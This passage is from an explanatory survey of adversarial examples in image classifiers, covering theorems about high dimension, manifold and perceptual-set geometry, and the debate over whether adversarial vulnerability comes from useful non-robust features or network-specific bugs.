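If U = 1 and ε = 1, fewer than 0.03% of pictures are safe with any classifier, however it is trained. A change of length 1, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, moves each value by less than five of the 255 brightness steps.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.7, and at that distance the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about two billion. Densities in 3,072 dimensions can be far larger. If a class's images were spread evenly over the darker half of every pixel's range, they would still look like static, yet their density would be 2^3,072, or about 10^925. For that class, the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18, and two random points in the whole cube are only about 23 apart. Photographs are much more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to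 be alike.

If natural pictures lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that adding a little random noise to each picture thickens the manifold, and the theorem then applies. This is correct, but the thickened set still fills only a tiny part of the cube, so U remains enormous.

The theorem is also weak for the L∞ norm, which most robustness research uses. Suppose a classifier labels every picture by whether one pixel value is above or below one half. An L2 change of slightly more than 0.5 flips any decision. But an attacker who may change all values by 8/255 can flip only the 6.3% of decisions in which that value is within 8/255 of one half. Shafahi and colleagues note that such cases come close to their bound, so a better proof would not remove the weakness.

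Shafahi and colleagues also used a thought experiment to separate dimension from other causes, in which each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels. The enlarged picture has b² times as many dimensions but no new information. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured as an L2 distance, grows by a factor of exactly b. The L2 norm of every picture grows by the same factor, so the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the picture doesn't change. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attributed to the training. With adversarial training, the safe distance doubled each time the width of the picture doubled, as they had predicted.

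Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 dimensions). Both collections have ten classes, but the networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the data distribution, not the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. CIFAR-10 pictures vary in more ways than digits do, so they are more spread out and U is smaller. The researchers call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs.

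### Why random noise seldom finds the errors

If most pictures lie so close to an error, one might expect random noise to cause errors all the time. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why it doesn't. Suppose a picture lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and someone adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, which is larger than ε. The probability that the noise carries the picture across is at most

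½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Random noise spreads its length over all the dimensions. With n = 3,072, typically only about 1/55 of that length points towards the boundary, so noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change usually covers less than a fifth of the distance. The chance that it crosses the boundary is at most about one in ten million.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. A small adversarial change could cause an error on about 90% of test pictures. For each of these pictures, they found the smallest adversarial change they could, then tried 2,000 random changes, each no longer than a given multiple of the adversarial change's length. The table shows the share of these pictures for which at least one random change caused an error.

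| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the adversarial change | CIFAR-10 test pictures (median over class pairs) | ImageNet pictures (ResNet50, a standard network) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | not measured |
| 5 times | 2.57% | not measured |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 2.5% |

Noise rarely causes errors, and does so even less often with the larger ImageNet pictures. But the flat-boundary formula does not fit the CIFAR-10 results well. It implies that 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack's change should produce an error for at most about one picture in 5,000, and they produced one for two in five. Either the real boundaries curve towards the pictures at greater distances, or the attack missed some closer errors.

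A developer who tests a network only with random noise can therefore conclude that it is stable. Training on noisy pictures helps little for the same reason. Sutton and colleagues found that such training hardly reduced vulnerability but greatly reduced accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on noisy digits, the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits.

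### Directions off the data manifold

Other explanations place the errors just outside the data, rather than among them as in the spheres experiment. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker can start from any point on the data manifold and step off it. A robust classifier must therefore be right throughout a tube around the manifold that extends in every dimension of the image space. A classifier can be wrong in much of this tube even if it is right everywhere on the manifold. The important number is the codimension, the dimension of the space minus that of the manifold.

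Their formulas show that training data can cover a surface densely and still cover very little of the space around it. In one example, the samples form a grid on a flat, two-dimensional sheet, spaced closely enough that balls of radius δ around them cover the whole sheet. In 3,072 dimensions, those balls cover at most about 0.1% of the tube of radius δ around the sheet. A classifier that is right within δ of every training example can therefore still be wrong in almost all of the tube.

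But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is right throughout the tube if the samples are dense enough and the tubes of different classes stay apart. The required density depends on the manifold and not on the space around it, so extra dimensions allow errors without making them unavoidable. In practice the condition is hard to meet, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold.

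*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training could produce errors off the manifold. We can picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet in a box, with red and blue points on it. In the paper's small experiments, the decision boundary moved close to the whole sheet early in training, then slowly formed shallow dimples that passed just below the red points and just above the blue ones. It did not form vertical walls between the colours, as one might expect. A short vertical step therefore changes the label, even if the nearest point of the other colour is far away. This would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise rather than like the other class.

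Shamir and colleagues tested this on real pictures by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, its narrowest layer had 128 numbers. Attacks that could only move off this manifold needed an average L2 change of 0.305, while attacks that had to stay on it needed 1.87, about six times as much. The changes along the manifold also looked more meaningful. One that turned an aeroplane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

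The sixfold difference is weaker evidence than it seems. If a network's gradient pointed in a random direction, limiting an attacker to 128 of 3,072 dimensions would make the required change about √(3,072/128) ≈ 4.9 times larger. For ImageNet the same calculation gives 6.5, and Shamir and colleagues measured 5.7. So networks may not be especially sensitive to directions off the manifold, and there may simply be many more of them. The autoencoder was also crude, since its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals, far more than the changes under study.

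Adversarial examples also occur on the manifold. The spheres experiment produced them there by design, and in work that Shamir and colleagues cite, other researchers found them in pictures of letters, clothes and faces. That work treats them as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new but natural-looking inputs. The usual attacks produce examples off the manifold, so the two explanations are compatible, though they call for different remedies. Improving accuracy on natural pictures should reduce errors on the manifold but won't necessarily affect errors off the manifold.

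Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that removing spare dimensions does not help against adversarial examples in practice, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole problem. They attribute the vulnerability to slow learning. In their example, a classifier separates birds from insects by wing length, which varies a lot, and by the presence of a beak, which varies little. Wing length alone cannot fully separate them, because a hummingbird has shorter wings than some insects. Gradient descent learns quickly from features that vary a lot and slowly from those that vary little. It soon classifies every example correctly but makes poor use of the beak, so the margin is small.

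Haldar and colleagues proved this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, training for much longer or using a different optimisation method made networks considerably more robust, although batch normalisation, a common network component, reduced the gain. The data and the number of dimensions stayed the same, so at least part of the vulnerability came from how the networks learned.

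### Which results carry over to photographs

Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem could not hold for handwritten digits. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them, far out along the direction in which digits vary most. A classifier that made all its errors there would be much more robust than the ordinary network they trained, which had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. A second region, along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contains only 0.01% of them but lies at an average distance of 0.084. On a sphere all directions are alike, so a given amount of error must be close to most points, but for real pictures the distance also depends on where the errors are.

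*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives the general condition under which the inevitability theorems do not apply. The data must be localised, meaning that nearly all of them fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy tiny regions next to each other. If the regions are also well separated, a robust classifier must exist. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

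Photographs very probably meet the first condition, since almost all of the cube looks like static. The evidence for the second is less direct. The closest spaniel and hound photographs Gao and colleagues could find were at least 160 apart, while changes of about 5.8 fooled the network, but they looked at only four pairs. People also classify pictures correctly after changes of the usual size, so it is possible for a system to do this.

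The theorems for all classifiers therefore assume too much about the data to show that errors near photographs are unavoidable. The results for random networks and for slow learning don't assume anything about how photographs fill the cube, but they cover only untrained or very simple networks. They suggest that how networks are initialized and what training rewards supply the missing premise, which is that odd regions lie close to natural pictures. High dimension then makes the errors easy for an attacker to reach and hard for a tester to find by chance.

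## How much of image space a network assigns to one concept

The theorems about high dimension don't establish how far odd regions extend in real networks, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure. They found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class vary in almost every direction of image space, while natural photographs of that class vary in only about 10 to 20 directions. They call this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, and they think it causes adversarial examples.

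### Sampling and measuring the set

A network gives each class a probability, which serves as its confidence. Salvatore and colleagues define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs for which this confidence exceeds a threshold, 0.9 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. To find members of the set, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the confidence fastest:

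x ← clip(x + α · ∇ₓ log p(x)),

where p is the confidence in the chosen class, α is the step size, and clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search stopped once the confidence reached the threshold. They collected up to a million such pictures for a class and estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways.

The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary appreciably. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances along n perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

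PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 20. If nearly all the variance is in one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

The second estimate, called two nearest neighbours, uses only local distances. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 but only 1.0002 for d = 3,000. In high dimensions, the volume around a point grows so fast with the radius that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples. The estimates for networks were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

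For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, it was about 10, while the neighbour method gave about 24 for the same photographs. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the ImageNet photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. CLIP's sets of matching pictures had about 135,000 dimensions. The search found matches for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random keystrokes, and all of them looked like static. Since even a meaningless description has matching pictures, what CLIP has learned about bedrooms can't explain these sets.

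### From dimension to distance

A simple model links the dimension of such a set to how easily an attacker can reach it. Salvatore and colleagues replace the set by a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, and each of them adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

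Suppose the pictures a network assigns to one concept form a flat set within the 3,072-dimensional space of all pictures. If the set has 20 dimensions, a random picture lies about 22.6 from it, roughly as far as from another random picture. If each class's set has 3,060 dimensions, the distance is only 1.4. Attackers are usually allowed to change a picture by about 1.7, so they could reach every class from almost any starting picture.

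The model also implies that a small reduction in dimension would be enough to make a network safe from attacks of the usual size. At d = 3,054 the distance already equals the budget, and at d = 250 it is 21.7. If the model were accurate, concepts would not need to be anywhere near as narrow as 20 dimensions.

### Two predictions on 18 networks

If wide sets cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public robustness leaderboard. Dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell as robust accuracy rose. The average squared distance from the starting noise was close to zero for the sets with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends, and searches that started from photographs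 instead of noise gave only slightly shorter distances.

Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 or so for photographs. The ratio varied widely between classes. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of its samples for these classes were recognisable animals. Another network, with 43.21% robust accuracy, had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples were unrecognisable.

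A network's set can have a lower dimension and still differ in shape from the set of photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural pictures hardly better than chance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives separate evidence of a mismatch. People chose among 12 categories for pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a reference picture. They did better on pictures made with a robust ResNet-50 than on those made with a standard one, but the robust network's equivalences still did not fully carry over to people or to other networks.

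The distances are harder to reconcile with robust accuracy. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, yet the network with 71.07% robust accuracy gets 29% of test pictures wrong when an attacker can change each picture by a distance of at most 1.7. It gets some of those wrong even without an attack. The two distances differ partly because an attacker only has to make some wrong class win, while the search has to reach 90% confidence in a particular class. The search also may not find the nearest member of the set, so its distances are upper bounds on the distance to that member.

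### What the estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence is a continuous function of the pixels, so if it is 0.95 for one picture, it stays above 0.9 for every picture in a small enough ball around that one, and the ball extends in all 3,072 directions. The same is true of a perfect classifier, and plausibly of people, since a picture of a cat still looks like a cat when any pixel value changes very slightly. The estimates therefore measure how widely a particular collection of samples spreads.

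That spread depends heavily on where the search starts. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for the participation ratio that a researcher will measure with N samples. When the researcher observes every pixel, it reduces to

1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true.

For a million pictures of pure noise, this gives about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues reported for standard networks. Their samples were about as spread out as the noise they started from, as one would expect if the search needed only tiny changes to make the network confident.

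It is still a real finding that practically any piece of static is close to an image the network confidently classifies as "cat". But the second prediction is a weaker test, because distance and participation ratio would tend to go together whatever the underlying cause. When the search barely moves the noise, the distance is short and the participation ratio stays high, but the farther it has to move the noise, the more chance the samples have to become alike.

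The estimates are also a poor guide to volume. Two classes cannot both have a confidence above 0.9 for the same picture, so the ten sets don't overlap and on average fill at most a tenth of the cube each, whatever their participation ratios. Tiny balls around a million random pictures would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 but practically no volume. An attacker needs a set to be close to the starting picture, and a set can be close to every picture while filling little of the space.

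*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows how much the search method affects what the samples look like. Fort and Whitaker also adjusted images to match descriptions in CLIP, but they built each image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all the layers together, with small random shifts and added noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and street scenes instead of static. The images that CLIP matches to a description therefore include both recognisable images and noise, and a search that starts from noise and adjusts individual pixels tends to find the noise.

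Two other studies suggest that the closeness does not depend on starting from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training pictures of other classes and let the search move only along d randomly chosen directions. They looked for the smallest d that usually let the search reach 50% confidence in a target class. In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a plane but misses another line. More generally, two randomly placed flat sheets usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. The image space here has 3,072 dimensions, so the target set has about 3,072 − d. For a standard network, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, which implies that each target set has more than 3,000 dimensions.

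In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary. For each image, they found the shortest change that caused an error, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and stayed short in most of the directions they sampled in between. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. Fifty directions are few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but the study measured distances from real photographs to the nearest errors, which is what matters for robust accuracy.

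### Comparing like with like

Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks' concepts by searching the whole cube, but sampled the human concepts by collecting photographs, which are only a small part of the images people can recognise. A million copies of one cat photograph, each with different faint noise added, have a participation ratio of about 3,063, the same as pure noise, yet a person sees the same cat in all of them.

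Someone could object that this example leaves out the variety among cats. A broader example would shrink varied ImageNet photographs of a class to 112 by 112 pixels and fill the rest of each 224 by 224 picture with fresh static. People would still recognise the animals. If pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the participation ratio rises from 20 to about 500. That is still far below 130,000, but nobody knows what ratio a thorough search of human perception would find.

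Reported figures vary even for photographs. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260, not 10, for single CIFAR-10 classes. But they also reported that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which means the ratio cannot exceed 98/0.9², or about 121. The figure of 10 is therefore more credible than 260.

Researchers can probe human concepts more directly. One established method, described in *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), adds white noise to pictures and uses people's answers to infer their template for a category. *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018) uses people's choices to guide a search through a network's feature space. The resulting samples classified about 500 online photographs from each of ten categories better than the white-noise templates did. Neither method searches all possible pictures,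 but both are closer to how the networks were tested.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) comes closest to an adversarial attack on people. It used robust networks to design changes to photographs. When the changes were limited to an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Under the ellipsoid model, a set with 20 dimensions would be about 158 from a random ImageNet-sized picture. Photographs are not random pictures, but the result suggests that human categories also reach well beyond the photographs that belong to them. The changes were still much larger than those that fool a standard network, so the mismatch between people and networks is real even if human categories have more than 20 dimensions.

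### Whether a lower dimension makes networks robust

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust unless their perceptual manifolds shrink towards human ones. The correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish this. Adversarial training could increase robustness by some other route, and the lower dimension could be a result of that robustness, because the search has to change the noise more before a robust network becomes confident. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Training one to do so and measuring its robust accuracy would be a more direct test.

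The fixed confidence threshold could also make the sets of robust networks look narrower than they are. Salvatore and colleagues set it at 80% on ImageNet, where robust networks typically have only 60 to 70% confidence in pictures they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 85%. The search therefore pushes a robust network well beyond its usual confidence, and many ordinary photographs of a class would fall outside that network's perceptual manifold.

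The earlier study by Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation. Among networks of different sizes without adversarial training, those with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. More training data raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it, even though a network trained that way learns nothing that helps it classify new images. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different measures and different kinds of robustness, but a low dimension is not a sign of good perception in general.

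The work supports parts of both positions. If almost every picture lies close to a confident example of every class, adversarial examples are an expected consequence of how these networks divide up image space. But Salvatore and colleagues treat that division as a grave mismatch with human perception. Their results also add to the evidence that compression alone does not explain adversarial examples. All 18 networks compress pictures to the same ten scores, yet their average participation ratios ranged from about 250 to nearly 3,072, so the difference must come from how developers designed and trained them.

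## Features that predict well but break under small changes

According to one influential account, training makes networks vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of frogs than in photographs of trucks. Using it makes a network more accurate, but an attacker can then reverse the texture without visibly changing the picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supported this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with an experiment that researchers still repeat and debate.

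### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that over the data it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over natural pictures. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker may make to each picture:

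E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on natural pictures, but small changes to those pictures can reverse its correlation with the label.

For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out how much correlation is left after an attack. If the weights have a total length of 1 and the attacker has an L2 budget of ε, it is

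ρ − ε/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the pictures along the direction of the weights. Take two features that both have a correlation of 0.3 with the label. If pictures vary along the first with a standard deviation of 5, an attacker needs a change of length 1.5 to cancel the correlation. If they vary along the second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 0.03 is enough. In this framework ordinary training treats the two alike, because its objective depends on the correlation and not on ε.

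### The relabelling experiment

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain anything that helps to classify ordinary pictures. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and change the picture slightly so that the network assigns it to that class. A cat might still look like a cat, but the network now classifies it as a deer.
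3. Relabel the picture with the target class, so the cat's label becomes "deer".
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one. They used CIFAR-10, with changes limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

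| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with the fixed rule is lower than with random targets but more convincing, as the same team explained in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature has no correlation with the new labels before the attack, but the attack shifts it slightly towards them, and a network might learn from that. If the rule relabels every cat as a dog, however, the feature still has a value of 0.9 on those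 pictures, so a network that relied on it would learn to label cats as dogs. A network that relied on visible features like this one would get almost every test picture wrong.

With the fixed rule, the new network never received a picture of a deer labelled "deer", yet it learned to recognise many real deer. This surprised people who considered adversarial examples quirks of a particular network, such as the "blind spots" that Szegedy and colleagues had described. If the first network had been sensitive to patterns unrelated to deer, a second network trained on those patterns would have learned nothing about deer.

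Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was just copying the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It could be copying the first one's features, but this would help on ordinary pictures only if those features were useful there.

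The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to find many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns will fool more than one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these pictures were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

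### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

The online journal Distill published several replies to the paper. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't involve shared patterns. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others of the same design, then looked for changes that made the target network choose a wrong class while the other ten still gave the right answer. In symbols, each step lowered

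L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where L is the error, f is the target network and the fᵢ are the other ten.

With a budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack transferred to the new network 52.1% of the time. The relabelling experiment failed when Nakkiran repeated it with the non-transferring examples. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, so it had learned from the features people can see.

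Even with ordinary attacks of this size, Nakkiran found that the new network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). Engstrom and colleagues report that the network in their version gave the correct label more often, so how much a network relies on the hidden patterns depends on how the attack is made.

Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip almost every decision. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

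Another complaint, from Nakkiran, was that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous because every dataset has them. Goh showed why by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture still predicts the label, but a small change to the input reverses its prediction, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. This is essentially Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

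Goh also built another kind of feature from CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. It adds together many fine-grained patterns that are each fragile and only weakly related to the label, but that together predict it well. The relabelling experiment can distinguish the two kinds, although the definition can't. If networks used only mixtures with a useless fragile part, an attack would reverse only that part, and a second network would learn nothing useful from the change.

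Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not be enough, because a network without any bugs could still rely on fragile patterns. They had not meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. They also counted Nakkiran's failed relabelling as support for their account of transfer, since the changes that didn't transfer were also the ones a new network learned nothing from.

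### "Squiggles" and a bet

The experiment also came up in a debate about AI risk. In a 2018 comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. On this view, adversarial examples already expose such squiggles in current networks. Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) cites the relabelling result against this view. If the patterns are predictive, gradient descent is "too smart" rather than "too dumb", because it found regularities that nothing in the training ruled out.

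In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a character named Simplicia makes the same argument. Her opponent, Doomimir, uses many of Yudkowsky's arguments and expects any such training method to produce squiggles. Simplicia answers that adversarial examples often correspond to features the network uses to classify ordinary pictures. She calls this "a much more optimistic story" because adversarial training can discourage a network from using those features.

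One reader replied by offering to bet money that changes to a picture could fool a target network even if people saw no difference and the answer stayed the same for a reference network trained on the same pictures as the target. Such changes should leave both the features people use and the features networks share mostly intact.

The reader would almost certainly have won, because Nakkiran had done nearly the same thing in 2019 with ten reference networks instead of one. That result is evidence against attributing every adversarial example to shared, predictive features. It doesn't refute Simplicia, who said only that adversarial examples "often" correspond to such features, and it leaves open whether training can also remove the ones that don't.

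### How much the account explains

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two kinds are. They first repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on relabelled pictures reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When the changes were of Nakkiran's non-transferring type, accuracy was only 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

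They then trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much these networks' average output changed, and divided this by the typical difference between natural pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the altered picture affects the other networks like a picture of another class. A score near 0 means the weakness is specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.05.

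| Budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 2.3% |

For an ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. The share was larger for adversarially trained networks, but this does not mean that they have more bugs, because far fewer attacks on them succeed. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 was 61.6%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

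Sharpness-aware training optimizes a model to keep working well when its weights change slightly. It removed most of the bugs but did not make the shared features harder to manipulate. An L2 change of 0.38 was enough on average to manipulate those features after either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct and that adversarial training helps with both.

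The score measures only whether networks of the same design share a weakness, which could come from either the design or a pattern in the data. It also covers only what a standard attack finds. Nakkiran's examples show that bugs exist at 8/255 too, although an attacker who isn't looking for them will rarely produce one.

Another part of the original case has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set. For each picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until both produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network, which suggested that the vulnerability depends on the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. It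 had gone back to using non-robust features, so editing the data is not enough to control which features a network learns. This apparently happened because a robust feature can be built out of many fragile ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether the patterns are useful more generally. The team made one version of CIFAR-10 with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones, trained networks on each by methods that don't use labels, and tested how well a simple classifier worked on what the networks had learned. One method was contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. With this method, the robust version gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, and the non-robust version gave 43%. The non-robust version's lowest result with any of the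 methods was 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so we should expect those features to suit training with labels best. Their result does show that a pattern can predict a label without helping much to describe a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation of the relabelling result, in which the changes activate many useful features that overlap inside the network.

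### What accuracy rewards

Ilyas and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show why the most accurate classifier may be fragile. Each class is a normal distribution around its own average, and the best classifier gives most weight to directions in which the classes differ a lot compared with the variation inside each class. Suppose the averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the standard deviations are 1 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. A classifier that uses only the first axis is right 84.1% of the time. The best classifier has the score

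x₁ + 40x₂

and is right 98.7% of the time. But the average member of a class lies only 0.125 from its boundary, compared with 1 for the less accurate classifier.

Ignoring the second axis here lowers accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, whereas it would not lower accuracy at all with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

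The fragile classifier in this example is the best possible one by the standard its designer set, so learning has not failed. The problem is that the designer asked only for accuracy, while people also want small changes not to matter. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". Compression isn't the cause, since both classifiers reduce two numbers to one. The mismatch between the designer's standard and what people want gives the "expected" side a better argument than compression does, but it also supports Chollet's complaint that networks perceive very differently from people.

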